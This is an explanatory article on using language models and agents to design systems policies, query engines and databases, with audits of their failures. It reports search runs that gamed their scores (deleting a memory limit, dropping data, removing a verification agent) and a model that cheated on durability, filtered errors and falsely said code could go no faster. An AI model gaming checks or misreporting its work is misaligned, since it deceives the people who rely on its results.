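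The comparison with evolutionary methods is more systematic. With a limit of 15 simulations, policies from OpenEvolve, FunSearch and Evolution of Heuristics gave response times 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as Glia's. Raising the limit to 100 helped a single Glia run little, because the run ended when the Researcher finished or its context window filled up. Running Glia several times and keeping the best policy solved this, and the other methods' response times were then 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as Glia's.

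Hamadanian and colleagues also tested the router on four real GPUs. They measured slowdown, the response time divided by the time the same request would take on an idle system. Glia's policy reduced slowdown by a factor of more than 4.5 compared with the shortest-queue policy. The numbers differed from the simulator's, but the ranking of the policies was similar. This test is stronger evidence than a simulator score, although a large service uses far more than four GPUs.

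### Do performance problems come with reliable verifiers?

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng and colleagues argue that AI suits this kind of research because performance problems "naturally admit reliable verifiers". Running a policy on a workload measures its speed directly. They say correctness is also easy to check, for example by confirming that the load balancer scheduled every task or that the router forwarded every packet. The code is also usually short enough for a person to read.

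The argument is convincing for speed on a fixed workload. For correctness, it depends on someone having written the right checks, and the programme's own experiments included several policies that exploited missing ones:

- A load balancer scored well by giving 97 percent of the experts zero weight.
- Another load balancer, which SIGOPS describes in an earlier post, got better results by dropping some of the work.
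- A program for placing language models on GPUs deleted the memory limit, caught the resulting error and carried on.
- A program for copying data between clouds left out some of the data, which cut the cost by 90 percent.
- One search removed the agent that verified a team's work, because the score penalized failures in verification.

Cheng and colleagues rightly say that errors such as dropped tasks and missing data are easy to check for. A rule that every expert must have at least one copy was enough to stop the first exploit, but the researchers added it only after the search had exploited its absence. A reliable verifier for these problems is therefore possible, but someone has to work out which rules it needs.

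As their main safeguard, Cheng and colleagues recommend letting the model edit only the code it is supposed to improve. The deleted memory limit and the missing data came from runs where the model could rewrite the whole file. Tighter limits also make unusual solutions less likely, so they suggest starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. They also recommend adversarial tests, separate validation workloads and a penalty for long programs, which discourages code with memorized answers.

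Random variation in the simulator can also distort a search. In the congestion-control task, network traffic started at slightly different times in each run, and GEPA rejected 89 to 97 percent of new programs, partly because of this noise. Cheng and colleagues advise scoring each candidate several times and using the median. They also propose testing in stages, from a rough cost model through more detailed simulators to the real system, so that only promising candidates reach the resource-intensive tests.

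In *Is Systems Research Really Just About Making Numbers Bigger?*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, accepts the argument about verifiers and extends it to the whole software industry, where he expects testing to become the most important skill. He points out that people were overfitting systems to benchmarks for decades before AI. His main disagreement with Cheng and colleagues is about what will hold research back. They expect automation to give researchers more time to choose problems. Brooker writes that optimization is useful only when it is aimed at the right problem, and he thinks choosing problems is already the bottleneck, partly because academics are cut off from the people who use their systems and partly because it takes more experience and judgement than optimization does.

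### What a simulator leaves out

Simulators are fast because they omit detail. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from the simulators' documentation. Vidur, which Glia used, represents the lengths of individual requests as a single total. One of the network models in ASTRA-sim, a simulator for large AI clusters, ignores congestion. FireSim, which simulates computer hardware, omits storage timing.

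Leaving a detail out of a simulator changes the choice of policy only if that detail affects some policies more than others. Suppose a simulator ignores network delays and predicts that policy A takes 100 milliseconds and policy B takes 110. If the network adds 20 milliseconds to both, A is still faster. But if A sends more data, so that the network adds 30 milliseconds to A and 10 to B, the real times are 130 and 120, and the simulator has ranked the slower policy first.

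Hwang and colleagues tested whether language models can tell when a faulty simulator's recommendation is still right. They introduced errors into a simulator for chatbot services and treated the original version as correct. The two problems in each of their 29 pairs have the same candidate designs, error and recommendation from the faulty simulator, but their workloads differ, so the recommendation is right for one problem and wrong for the other. GPT-6 Astra solved both problems in a pair in 79 of 87 attempts, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 65. The other eleven models solved both in fewer than half of their attempts. About a quarter of the responses that identified the error still chose the wrong design.

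Comparing a simulator with a real system helps only for policies similar to those compared. *AgentServeSim* (2026) notes that developers usually validate simulators of chatbot services under the default policies. A new policy changes which requests wait and which data stay in memory, so small errors can build up over many steps. Its own simulator was within 5.5 percent of the real average completion time in 20 comparisons under newer policies. On one type of GPU, the error was largest for short programs under light traffic, where the simulator ignored a delay of about 60 milliseconds after each idle period. An error of a few percent would hardly affect the result for Glia's router, but if it favoured one policy, it could reverse a gain as small as the 6 percent for spot instances.

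*Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) describes what a simulator needs for an automated search to rely on it. The simulator must model the parts of the system together, because effects such as a series of evictions arise from their interaction. It must also produce the same results from the same starting conditions, so that a change in score reflects a change in the policy.

Copying the structure of the real system isn't always enough. *AI-Driven Research for Databases* (2026) describes a simulator of PostgreSQL's buffer cache, the part of memory that holds recently used data. A coding assistant built the simulator from PostgreSQL's code, and the researchers assumed that policies developed in it would transfer back to the database. When this wasn't enough, they alternated between improving the policy and improving the simulator. The final simulator assigns 100 microseconds to a random read from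 disk and 200 to evicting modified data, and its score includes latency. If the simulator changes along with the policy, a better score may come from either one, so Hwang and colleagues recommend keeping a separate reference that the search can't change.

### Old traces and new workloads

Even a perfectly accurate simulator tests a policy only on the workloads it is given. If spot instances in the recorded traces usually return within an hour, a search may find a policy that waits an hour for them. When outages become longer, jobs under that policy will lose the hour and then run at full price anyway.

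Cheng and colleagues say that training on a single pattern of spot availability produced policies that did worse on new workloads. The experiment they cite doesn't show this clearly, because the results look similar for a policy developed with 3 percent of the training traces and one developed with all of them. More feedback did not always help. In the spot-instance task, showing the model only the total cost led to a 7.7 percent cost reduction, compared with 13.0 percent for showing the five worst cases and 10.2 percent for showing detailed results for every trace. Cheng and colleagues attribute the decline from 13.0 to 10.2 percent to overfitting.

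Glia's experiments include a clearer example, in which a policy written by a person failed. Hamadanian and colleagues tested Alizadeh's router, which had done so well on the original workload, with a larger model, newer GPUs and requests with long prompts and short answers. The goal was to start at least 90 percent of answers within 1.5 seconds. Alizadeh's router met this goal only up to 1.5 requests per second and started answers more slowly than the simple policies it had previously beaten. Glia designed a new router for this workload that met the goal up to 7 requests per second. That doesn't show that Glia's policies generalize better, because the new router was designed for these conditions. Glia's original router is also less effective when memory is plentiful and requests are short.

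Replaying more traces also wouldn't show how a policy affects the availability of spot instances, because the recorded availability stays the same whatever the policy does. In a real cloud, if thousands of jobs use the same policy and move to the cheapest region, they may use up its spare machines.

For some properties, a simple rule can replace much of this testing. Suppose a job has W hours of work left and starting a new machine takes d hours. If full-price machines are always available and don't fail, a policy that switches to one no later than W + d hours before the deadline, and stays there, will finish on time whatever happens to the spot instances. GEPA's single-region policy includes a similar check, but it can switch back to spot instances under certain conditions. Cheng and colleagues checked that it met every deadline in their traces but did not prove that it always would.

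## Whole query engines tested against an established database

A query engine is easier to test than a scheduling policy, because it can run on real data while an agent is still writing it. Two research groups had language models write whole engines and, during development, checked the engines' answers against established databases such as DuckDB, an open-source system for analytical queries. The engines were several times as fast as DuckDB, but an audit in November 2026 found that engines generated with one group's system gave wrong answers on valid data.

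### The price of accepting any query

A general-purpose engine has to accept any table and any valid query. To add up a column, it looks up the column's type and passes the rows through a chain of operators written for arbitrary input. Some engines, such as the research system Umbra, avoid part of this work by compiling each query into machine code. They still store tables in a general format, because their designers can't know which queries users will run.

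Many users don't need that freedom. Lao and Trummer cite an analysis of Redshift, Amazon's analytical database service, which found that in half of the clusters, 80 percent of queries were exact repeats.

TPC-H's first query shows what code for a known query can leave out. It groups order lines by return code and line status and adds up the quantities and prices in each group. A general engine would typically keep the totals in a hash table, which handles any number of groups but has to compute a location for every key. GenDB, the system built by Lao and Trummer, wrote its code for three return codes and two statuses, and numbered the groups from 0 to 5:

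group = 2 × return code + line status.

The totals then fit in an array of six 64-byte entries. Each thread's array takes 384 bytes, which fits easily in the processor's fastest cache.

TPC-H's third query can have four million groups, so it needs a different design. If each of 64 threads kept its own table at 12 bytes per group, the tables would take up about 3 gigabytes, but the test machine's largest cache held only 44 megabytes. GenDB used one shared table instead and stored the keys separately from the totals, so that the 16 megabytes of keys fit in the cache.

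The formula for the first query works only if there are exactly three return codes. If the supplier introduced a fourth, its rows would get group numbers 6 and 7, which are outside the array. A synthesized engine gets part of its speed from assumptions like this one, which can stop being true when the data change.

### How Bespoke OLAP builds an engine

OLAP stands for online analytical processing, the kind of work TPC-H represents. Bespoke OLAP, from the Technical University of Darmstadt, starts from what its developers call a contract, which contains the table definitions, the SQL templates with a permitted range for each parameter, and the data. The agent has four tools, which let it compile code, run the engine and compare its answers with DuckDB's, inspect files and data, and apply edits.

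The agent plans the storage layout before it writes any query code, because a later change to the layout would affect every query. In the TPC-H examples in *Bespoke OLAP*, the agent sorted the order lines by shipping date so that queries about a range of dates could skip whole blocks of rows. It also stored each line's discounted price in advance, which saved a multiplication per row in 13 queries.

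Next, the agent writes a data loader and one function for each template, aiming only for correct answers. In the first version of *Bespoke OLAP*, from March 2026, 17 of the 22 TPC-H functions were correct on the first attempt, and the agent fixed the other five within a few steps.

Four rounds of optimization follow. In the first, the agent sees how many rows each step of a DuckDB plan actually produced, which helps it rule out the worst join orders. In the second, it adds timers to its own code to look for the slow parts. In the third, it receives a file of techniques from database research, and in the fourth, it receives instructions to review the code as an expert database engineer would. A final stage spreads each query over several processor cores.

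The fourth round led to some of the boldest changes. For TPC-H's first query, the earlier rounds had produced a well-tuned scan of every shipping date. The agent instead split the table into groups when loading it and sorted each group by date. The query could then use binary search to find the end of its date range in each group and add up the rows before that point.

The published TPC-H engine took about 15,000 model and tool calls to build, so each one had to be quick. Bespoke OLAP therefore uses hot reload, which keeps the database process running with the data in memory. When the agent edits a function, the system recompiles only that part and swaps it in, cutting the wait for a result from minutes to seconds. Each query template also gets its own conversation, so the model doesn't have to track the details of the other queries.

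The system saves a snapshot of the code after every change. A monitor outside the agent's control compares the new code's running time with that of the last accepted version, and restores that version if the new code is slower. The developers added this monitor because agents often failed to notice that a change had made things worse, and made more edits instead of undoing it.

### GenDB's five agents

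GenDB divides the work among five agents. The Workload Analyzer studies the queries, the data and the hardware, including processor cache sizes. The Storage/Index Designer converts the raw files into compact columns and builds indexes. The Query Planner chooses the steps for each query, and the Code Generator turns them into a program, usually in C++. The Query Optimizer then measures the program and revises it until it is fast enough or the budget runs out.

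*Demonstrating GenDB* follows this process for TPC-H's third query. The first program took 593 milliseconds and spent 91 percent of that time filling a one-gigabyte array with zeros, although it needed to store only 3.5 million entries. The optimizer replaced the array with a compact structure, changed how the program reads files and ran one of the filters in parallel. The final version took 27 milliseconds.

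Dividing the work can also lead to misunderstandings. The Storage/Index Designer stored decimal numbers as integers and recorded the scale in a document for the other agents, but they sometimes ignored it. For example, with a scale of 100, a discount of 0.05 is stored as 5 and a price of 20.00 as 2,000. Their product is 10,000, which must be divided by 100 to return to the same scale. Without that division, the program reports a discount of 100.00 instead of 1.00. Comparing the results with those of another database catches this mistake immediately, because it affects nearly every row.

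Some faulty programs never finished, often because a hash table filled up and the code kept looking for a free slot. GenDB stops a query after 300 seconds and an agent after 30 minutes, then goes back to the best earlier version.

### Speed, time and money

Both groups used TPC-H and a second benchmark with real data. Bespoke OLAP used CEB, a set of query templates over the film database IMDb. GenDB used SEC-EDGAR, which uses 5 gigabytes of financial statements filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Lao and Trummer generated 1,000 random queries for SEC-EDGAR and selected six varied ones.

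| Engine and workload | Total time | Speedup over DuckDB | Speedup over Umbra | Model fees | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke OLAP, TPC-H (22 queries, one thread) | 4.4 s | 11.2 | 7.2 | $276 | 10–30 hours |
| Bespoke OLAP, CEB (15 queries, one thread) | 0.4 s | 45.3 | 9.6 | $303 | 10–30 hours |
| GenDB, TPC-H (5 queries, many threads) | 0.21 s | 2.8 | 2.8 | $14 | 91 minutes |
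| GenDB, SEC-EDGAR (6 queries, many threads) | 0.33 s | 5.0 | 3.9 | $23 | 140 minutes |

The two systems' results are not comparable with each other, because the groups used different machines, amounts of data and numbers of threads. All the data were in memory, and the queries only read them, so the experiments did not test durability.

The Bespoke OLAP engines were faster than DuckDB on every query in the table, by factors of 2.8 to 102 on TPC-H and 11.6 to 1,500 on CEB. They were slower than Umbra on two queries. The researchers left out one CEB query because DuckDB's running time on it varied widely. With many threads, the engines were 6.1 times as fast as Umbra on TPC-H but only 1.9 times as fast on CEB.

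A speedup in total time mainly reflects the slowest queries. If one query drops from 10 seconds to 1 and another from 1 second to 0.5, the two together run 7.3 times as fast, although the second runs only twice as fast. On CEB, the first Bespoke OLAP engine improved the total time 9.8-fold but the median query 4.7-fold.

Bespoke OLAP costs much more per engine than its developers' summaries suggest. The paper's introduction gives a figure of a few dollars, and the project page gives about $10 per engine. The measured cost was $121 to $125 per engine in the first version, which used GPT 5.2 Codex, and $276 to $303 in the published version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.7. The published TPC-H engine saves about 45 seconds over DuckDB each time it runs all 22 queries. If the machine costs a dollar an hour, the engine pays for itself after about 22,000 such runs, or sooner if getting answers faster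 has value of its own.

In the first version of the paper, custom storage raised the speedup over DuckDB on TPC-H from 5.2 times with plain columns to 11.8 times, but on CEB only from 8.1 to 9.7. The published version reports much larger gains from custom storage on CEB, but its plain-column figures are identical to those in the first version, even though it used a different model and a newer DuckDB. The researchers apparently didn't rerun the plain-column tests, so the first version offers the fairer comparison.

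Lao and Trummer tested whether GenDB needs five agents. On TPC-H, the five agents' code took 236 milliseconds, and code from a single agent with hints about database optimization took 281. That difference is small, given that the full system's reported totals range from 214 to 249 milliseconds. The gap was much wider on SEC-EDGAR, where the full system's code took 328 milliseconds and the single agent's took 752 with hints and 1,325 without. They attribute this to training data, which contain plenty of advice about TPC-H but little about SEC-EDGAR. The five agents also cost slightly less than a single one.

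Luck matters too. In one experiment, GenDB's first program for TPC-H's eighteenth query took 12.1 seconds, and in another it took 45 milliseconds.

### Comparing the answers

Both systems rely on differential testing. Bespoke OLAP compares its engine's answers with DuckDB's for random parameter values from the permitted ranges. It repeats this on several scaled-down versions of the data so that code with memorized row numbers or counts will fail. In a blog post, its developers call this continuous fuzz testing and describe it as one of the essential parts of autonomous generation.

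The tests caught mistakes. In the first version, the agent ran 467 checks on the TPC-H engine, and 1.5 percent failed. For CEB, whose data is less regular, 10.2 percent of 362 checks failed.

Lao and Trummer later added fuzz tests for GenDB with different parameters and test databases, and the generated code passed them. But *Demonstrating GenDB* acknowledges that agreement on a set of test databases doesn't imply agreement on all possible ones.

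Without a reference answer, neither system can check its work this way. The published version of *Bespoke OLAP* limits the method to workloads whose correct results are known in advance. Lao and Trummer recommend that experts read the generated code, and consider this easier than writing fast code by hand. Reading the code is realistic for GenDB's 289-line program for TPC-H's third query, but much less so for Bespoke OLAP's TPC-H engine, which has about 11,600 lines. Lao and Trummer offer no guarantee of correctness for people who ask questions in ordinary language instead of SQL.

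### Wrong answers for 16 of 28 templates

Lao and Trummer (2026), in *Stop Handcrafting Your Engine! GenDB-V*, looked for mistakes that Bespoke OLAP's tests had missed. They had a stake in the result. Their paper introduces a rival system, GenDB-V, which generates an engine together with a machine-checked proof, and the audit supports their case for proofs.

They generated new engines for all 22 TPC-H templates and the six SEC-EDGAR templates instead of auditing the ones the Darmstadt group had published. They used SynnoDB, the maintained version of the Bespoke OLAP code, with Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than the Darmstadt group had used. They then read the generated code to find its assumptions and built databases that broke those assumptions but still obeyed the declared types and keys. The engines gave wrong answers for ten of the TPC-H templates and all six SEC-EDGAR templates.

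These are the faults they found in the TPC-H code:

| TPC-H query | Assumption in the code | Valid data that break it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 6, 14, 15 | Amounts fit in 32 bits | Very high line prices |
| 21 | An order has at most 64 lines | An order with 70 lines |
| 7 | Goods ship after the order date | An earlier shipping date |
| 7, 9, 11 | Every nation has a different name | Two nations with the same name |
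| 2 | Nation keys are below 32 | A higher key |
| 10 | Every order brings in revenue | An order with zero revenue |

The first of these faults is an overflow. A signed 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647. Suppose a program stores prices in cents and multiplies them by the percentage left after a discount. For a line price of $100,000 and a discount of 5 percent, it computes 10,000,000 × 95 = 950,000,000, which fits. For $300,000, the product is 2,850,000,000, which is too large. The result typically wraps around to −1,444,967,296, so the program adds about −$144,497 to the total instead of $285,000, without an error message. TPC-H's data generator never produces a line price above about $105,000, so this program would pass every test on the benchmark's own data.

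The code for query 21 handles at most 64 lines per order, probably because the processor works on 64 bits at a time and can store one yes-or-no mark per line in a single number. TPC-H's generated orders have at most seven lines, but a real wholesaler could easily receive an order with 70.

Most of the SEC-EDGAR faults also came from assumptions about values. The code for four queries failed on negative fiscal years or industry codes, which the declared types allow. Two queries mishandled custom labels that a company had defined in a different filing. Another miscounted any group with more than 2²⁴ rows, about 16.8 million. A counter stored as a 32-bit floating-point number also stops increasing at 2²⁴, because it can't represent the next whole number.

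The most serious fault appeared on the original data, without a special database. The code for SEC-EDGAR's sixth query used a very large negative number to mean "no result". For one currency that the generation tests hadn't tried, the real total was even lower than that number, so the engine treated the group as empty and returned 21 rows instead of 22. Lao and Trummer don't name the currency, but totals in Indonesian rupiah, for example, are much larger numbers than totals in dollars.

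At least one fault was found in 16 of the 28 templates, but that count is a poor guide to how often a user would get a wrong answer. Only the currency fault appeared on the original data. Some of the other cases, such as negative fiscal years, are unlikely in practice. Bespoke OLAP's contract also includes the dataset as well as the table definitions, and on that reading an engine may rely on whatever is true of the dataset. But business data change, and the Darmstadt group suggests regenerating the engine as often as every night when new data arrive. Regeneration would then fix a fault triggered by a high price or a long order only if the tests on the new data exposed it. The other 12 templates may also contain faults that the audit missed.

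A web search in December 2026 turned up no reply from the Darmstadt group, although the audit was only about a month old.

Established databases have bugs of this kind too. Lao and Trummer mention a testing tool called EET, which found 35 logic errors in five database systems, including one in PostgreSQL that had gone undetected for 20 years. But thousands of users have run their own data through PostgreSQL, whereas a synthesized engine starts with one workload and its tests.

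### Data that the tests never contained

A test of a query engine consists of a database and a set of parameter values. Bespoke OLAP's random tests vary the parameters widely but take all their data from one source. A scaled-down copy of that data has fewer rows and no new kinds of rows. If no order in the original has more than seven lines, the tests will not include an order with 65 lines, no matter how many dates and countries they use. Tests on positive numbers missed the bug in the earlier list function for the same reason.

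The agent makes this worse because it studies the data to find shortcuts, so its assumptions tend to be true of the database that the tests use. If a programmer who had never seen the data guessed a limit of five lines per order, the tests might expose the mistake, but an agent that has looked up the maximum will choose a limit that passes.

The currency fault is different because the data that trigger it were already present. Suppose there are 100 currencies and only one exposes the fault. Each random test has a 1 percent chance of picking that currency, so the probability that 20 tests all miss it is 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent. After 300 tests, the probability of having missed it falls to 5 percent. Testing each currency once would take 100 tests and be certain to find the fault, provided that no other parameter matters.

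To catch the other faults, the tests need different data, such as the highest price that the declared type allows, two nations with the same name or an order with hundreds of lines. Alternatively, the system could check the assumptions when it loads data. The loading code reads every row anyway, so it could also confirm that no order has more than 64 lines. If one does, the system could send the query to a general-purpose engine, as Bespoke OLAP already does for queries outside its contract. But these checks cover only assumptions that someone has noticed, and Lao and Trummer found theirs by reading the code.

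## Case reports of databases written by coding agents

GenDB and Bespoke OLAP write engines for a short list of known queries. A general-purpose database has to handle queries that aren't known in advance, let several users change the data at once, and keep their changes after a crash. In 2026 a few developers had language models write or rewrite such databases and published accounts of how it went. Each account covers a single project, and most of the developers are promoting the database they describe. The accounts are good evidence that a particular fault can happen, but not of how often it does.

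### A lookup that read every row

SQLite is a small open-source database that runs inside other programs, such as phone apps and web browsers. A language model rewrote it in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rules out many memory errors. The rewrite compiled and passed its own tests, but a basic lookup of one row took about 20,000 times as long as in SQLite.

SQLite gives every row in a table an integer, the rowid, and keeps the rows in a B-tree sorted by that number. If a table declares `id` as its integer primary key, `id` is another name for the rowid, so SQLite can find row 42 by descending two or three levels of the tree. The rewrite's function for recognizing such queries, `is_rowid_ref`, wrongly returned false, so the rewrite read the whole table and compared each row's `id` with 42.

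A full scan still finds the right row, so a test that checks only the answer will pass. Scanning ten times as many rows takes about ten times as long, so the delay grows with the table.

### One model, three kinds of prompt

Readers of the first article about this rewrite asked whether a model could repair the code. Vagabond Research's *AI Does Not Replace Developers. It Amplifies What They Lack* reports an attempt by the same author. The author played a novice, a mid-level developer and a database expert, and prompted the same model about the same code in each role. All three attempts started from a benchmark on 1,000 rows, in which the rewrite was 6,851 times slower than SQLite at fetching one row by its identifier, but only 38 times slower at fetching all the rows.

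The novice pasted in the figures and wrote "its kinda slow can u make it faster". The model changed compiler settings and reduced tracing overhead, which helped a little, but it never found the cause of the slow lookups. After seven prompts, the code was 4.5 times as fast.

The model had blamed query preparation, so the mid-level developer asked why the two figures were so far apart when both queries go through the same preparation. A few prompts later, the developer asked for the query plan, which showed a scan where SQLite's plan had a search. Fixing two faults brought the lookup from 6,851 times slower than SQLite to 36 times slower, and the session ended with a 270-fold improvement.

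The expert worked out likely causes before writing the first prompt. Inserting rows one at a time was 615 times slower than in SQLite, but inserting them in a batch was only 13 times slower, so some slow operation had to be running after every statement. The expert suspected that the database was forcing its log to disk each time. The model identified the function behind the slow lookups in its first reply, and the final improvement was 900-fold. A lookup that started 6,851 times slower than SQLite would still be more than seven times slower after that improvement.

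The model also cheated on durability, according to the article, and admitted it only when caught. Durability is easy to trade for speed because a write finishes sooner if it doesn't wait for the disk, and the database gives the same answers unless a power failure loses data. At other times the model benchmarked the wrong program or filtered errors out of its output, which made the timings look valid. In the expert's session, it wrongly said eleven times that the code couldn't get any faster.

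By the article's own description, the expert had more tools than the mid-level developer, although Vagabond Research says they had the same ones and attributes the gap between them to their questions alone. Both had the benchmark figures and query plans, but the expert also had profilers, two further benchmarks and differential testing against SQLite and another Rust version of it. The novice's session stopped after seven prompts, while the mid-level developer used 32 and the expert at least 38. One person played all three roles, once each, and had already listed six bugs in the code. The experiment still shows that one model can miss a fault when given a vague prompt and find it when given a precise one.

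*The Bug That Shipped*, a later post by the same author, describes a larger test. Over 3,000 trials, five models wrote code for ten common causes of production failures and then reviewed it. The author had assumed that models couldn't tell when their code was faulty, but concluded that they can when prompted with the right question.

### pgrust's four attempts

Michael Malis and Jason Seibel set out to make pgrust, a version of PostgreSQL in Rust, pass PostgreSQL's regression suite. Malis used to run very large PostgreSQL installations. The suite for version 18.3 consists of about 46,000 SQL queries and the output that PostgreSQL should give for them.

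In the first attempt, coding agents added one feature at a time. *pgrust*, the first post about the project on Malis's blog (malisper.me), reports 250,000 lines of code after two weeks, with a third of the tests passing. A week later, according to the blog, 10 to 20 agents were working in parallel and about 67 percent of the tests passed. The pass rate reached 96 percent after about four weeks and then stopped rising.

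Most of the trouble was in the planner, according to malisper.me's *Postgres in Rust*. To find the names of users over 30, PostgreSQL's plan uses a single step that reads the table, filters it and returns the names, but the agents had built three separate steps. Both designs can return the right rows, but PostgreSQL's planning code is written for the single step, and dozens of such differences made the remaining tests impractical to pass. Malis suspected that there were more of them in replication and backups, and gave up on this version.

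| Attempt | Method | Result | Model costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents add features one by one | 96% of tests pass | $1,600 |
| 2 | A conventional tool, c2rust, translates PostgreSQL's C code | 100% pass, but the code is nearly impossible to clean up | Not given |
| 3 | Agents rewrite that translation piece by piece | The pieces don't fit together | $50,000 |
| 4 | The same, with connections between pieces checked early | 100% pass, about 8 times slower than PostgreSQL | $50,000 |

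The second version switched off many of Rust's safety checks, which defeated the purpose of using Rust. The third failed because agents working separately had translated the same PostgreSQL type in different ways. About ten thousand connections between pieces didn't match, and nobody noticed until the agents tried to join the pieces.

malisper.me's *pgrust passes 100% of the Postgres regression tests* announced the fourth version in June. It also passed PostgreSQL's isolation tests, which check how simultaneous transactions affect each other.

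In *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?*, Feng found no sign that pgrust's developers had altered PostgreSQL's tests. Feng founded a PostgreSQL distribution called Pigsty, so he has a stake in PostgreSQL. He had a model compare 18 of the test files with the originals, and all were identical. But pgrust's public test script ran the files one after another, whereas PostgreSQL's test program runs about twenty sessions at once. The script also turned off fsync, the operation that forces data to disk. That is normal for regression tests, but it means that passing them is no evidence of durability.

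Malis says he gave the agents PostgreSQL's code from the start. The successful version followed the structure of that code much more closely than the first attempt did. Feng, however, describes the first attempt as a clean-room rewrite, meaning one done without the original code, and contrasts it with the translation that succeeded.

Malis later compared individual functions in pgrust with PostgreSQL's, using proofs for some and millions of test inputs for others. After covering about 15 percent of the system, he had found about 100 bugs in pgrust and about 20 in PostgreSQL itself. pgrust had already passed the whole regression suite, which detected none of these bugs.

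A faster version followed in July. *Rebuilding Postgres for 300x faster analytics* (malisper, 2026) reports that this version was 30 percent faster than PostgreSQL on transactions and 300 times as fast on ClickBench, a benchmark of analytical queries. Feng had pointed out that earlier claimed speedups of this kind came from a new storage layout and a new way of running queries, so they are weak evidence about the effect of translating code into Rust.

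The latest version of pgrust, from October, is still experimental. In *pgrust v0.4-beta*, Malis (2026) advises people to keep standard PostgreSQL for any data they can't risk losing and to try pgrust on copies or test workloads. The new memory manager slows some large analytical queries and rejects a few. Support for add-ons is also incomplete. In July, Feng found that pgrust had ported twelve of the modules that ship with PostgreSQL, while more than 500 extensions were in practical use.

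### DoltLite passes SQLite's tests

DoltHub makes Dolt, a database whose users can branch, merge and compare tables the way programmers do with code. In March 2026 its chief executive, Tim Sehn, spent a week and $3,000 having coding agents add these features to SQLite, and he didn't read the code they wrote. DoltHub's *A Week In Gas Town* describes how the agents kept SQLite's query layer and replaced the B-tree storage below it with a Prolly tree, a related structure that lets versions of a table share their unchanged parts.

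DoltLite passed all 87,000 of SQLite's acceptance tests by the first afternoon. On the third day the agents wrote their own tests, including one to check that the work of finding or changing a row grew only logarithmically with the table's size, and DoltLite passed those too. But when Sehn ran sysbench, a speed test with larger tables, DoltLite was slow and kept crashing because the agents had built a tree that could have only two levels.

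Two weeks after the release, a colleague spent a couple of days reading the code. DoltHub's *DoltLite Code Review Highlights* (2026) reports three serious faults in code that had passed the available tests:

- DoltLite saved a change by adding data to the end of the file and then overwriting a pointer at the start. It forced both writes to disk together, so the pointer could get there first. A power cut at that moment could leave it pointing to data that was never saved.
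- When opening a file, the code ignored errors in loading the record that led to every branch. A user could lose the whole database without seeing an error.
- If two connections each committed a change, the first commit could disappear from the history. The reviewer reproduced this and found other sequences in which the data itself vanished.

Sehn replied the next day in DoltHub's *Improving DoltLite* that he had used an agent to address the feedback in six hours. Less than a week after the review, DoltHub (2026) adopted DoltLite as a company project, citing a few users who found it robust.

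The later improvements came mainly from new tests. According to DoltHub's *Agents Need Tests* (2026), Sehn had an agent write 1,935 tests that compare DoltLite's version control with Dolt's, and these found real bugs. New speed tests showed that the agents had tuned DoltLite for large transactions and tables with integer keys, because sysbench measured those. Small transactions and tables with other kinds of keys had remained slow.

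In June DoltHub (2026) still expected any remaining bugs to be in version control. By the end of August, DoltLite was in beta. DoltHub's *DoltLite Beta* (2026) reports that the database passes all 5.8 million queries in another public suite, sqllogictest, and 99.46 percent of 892,277 SQLite tests. Many of the 4,809 tests it does not pass check internal details, such as rowids, that DoltLite changed on purpose. Reading from files is about as fast as in SQLite, but small writes saved one at a time take about three times as long.

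### Inherited tests and agent-written tests

People decided the expected answers in PostgreSQL's and SQLite's test suites before the new code existed. An agent that writes both the code and the tests can put the same misunderstanding into both, which may be how the two-level tree passed a test for growing tables. The old suites also contain decades of unusual cases and past bugs that nobody would think to put in a prompt. Agents can write useful tests if the expected answers come from elsewhere, as in the comparisons between DoltLite and Dolt.

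However, an inherited test suite covers only the original software's behavior. SQLite's tests don't test merging branches. DoltLite's storage works differently, so it also skips the tests of SQLite's journal and write-ahead log, the files SQLite uses to recover from a crash. It therefore needs new crash tests for the part where the reviewer found the durability fault. DoltHub has written some for specific crash scenarios.

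The public tests also don't include everything the original developers know. SQLite's developers sell their most thorough suite, TH3, separately, and Feng recalls that PostgreSQL's developers misunderstood for twenty years how Linux reports failed writes to disk. A large suite can discourage good changes. Sehn watched an agent start a major redesign, break 200 tests and undo all its work.

SQLite and PostgreSQL are open source, so besides having tests to work from, the models had probably seen the databases' code in training, and the pgrust and DoltLite agents could also consult it directly. Their success is evidence that agents can translate and adapt a well-tested database, but much weaker evidence that they could design a new one. The model that wrote the slow SQLite rewrite had probably seen SQLite's code too, so familiarity with the original doesn't guarantee a good copy.

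Neither kind of suite, as these projects ran them, covers power cuts at arbitrary moments or months of simultaneous use. Those need separate crash and concurrency tests. In April, when pgrust passed two thirds of its tests, Malis warned that a database can pass such suites and still have faults that only real workloads expose. He asked people with small projects to run pgrust alongside their existing databases.

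## A query engine generated together with a machine-checked proof

Lao and Trummer's audit found wrong answers for 16 of 28 templates generated with Bespoke OLAP's method. They then built GenDB-V so that correctness would no longer depend on the test data. In GenDB-V, a coding agent writes a fast program for a query and a proof that the program is correct on every database that the table definitions allow. The agent never writes the statement to be proved, because it could drop a condition from the query, by mistake or to get its code accepted, and then prove its program correct for the wrong query.

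GenDB-V can generate a program for one SQL template, as GenDB and Bespoke OLAP do, or a general-purpose engine that accepts any query in a supported part of SQL.

### From SQL text to a requirement

SQLSpec is Lao and Trummer's mathematical definition of what SQL queries mean. It has a building block for each kind of operation, such as reading a table, filtering rows or counting them. An ordinary program, not a language model, translates each query into these blocks, so the same query always produces the same requirement.

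The paper's running example uses a table called `readings` with one column, `value`, which holds whole numbers of zero or more. The template counts the readings above some threshold:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) AS n FROM readings WHERE value > $1;
```

The blank is `$1`, and k is the number that fills it. GenDB-V parses the text with SQLGlot, an open-source SQL parser, looks up the table and column, and uses PostgreSQL's rules to work out that both `value` and k are 64-bit integers. The translator then maps each part of the query to one SQLSpec block. The result is a small tree that reads table 0, keeps the rows whose column 0 is greater than k, and counts them. This one-to-one mapping keeps the translator short enough for a person to check, which is important because no proof covers the translator.

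For a database D whose table has the rows R, the filter keeps

F_k(D) = [r ∈ R | x(r) > k],

which is the list of rows r whose value x(r) is greater than k. If the readings are 5, 5, 9 and 0 and k is 4, the filter keeps 5, 5 and 9, including the duplicate, and the count is 3.

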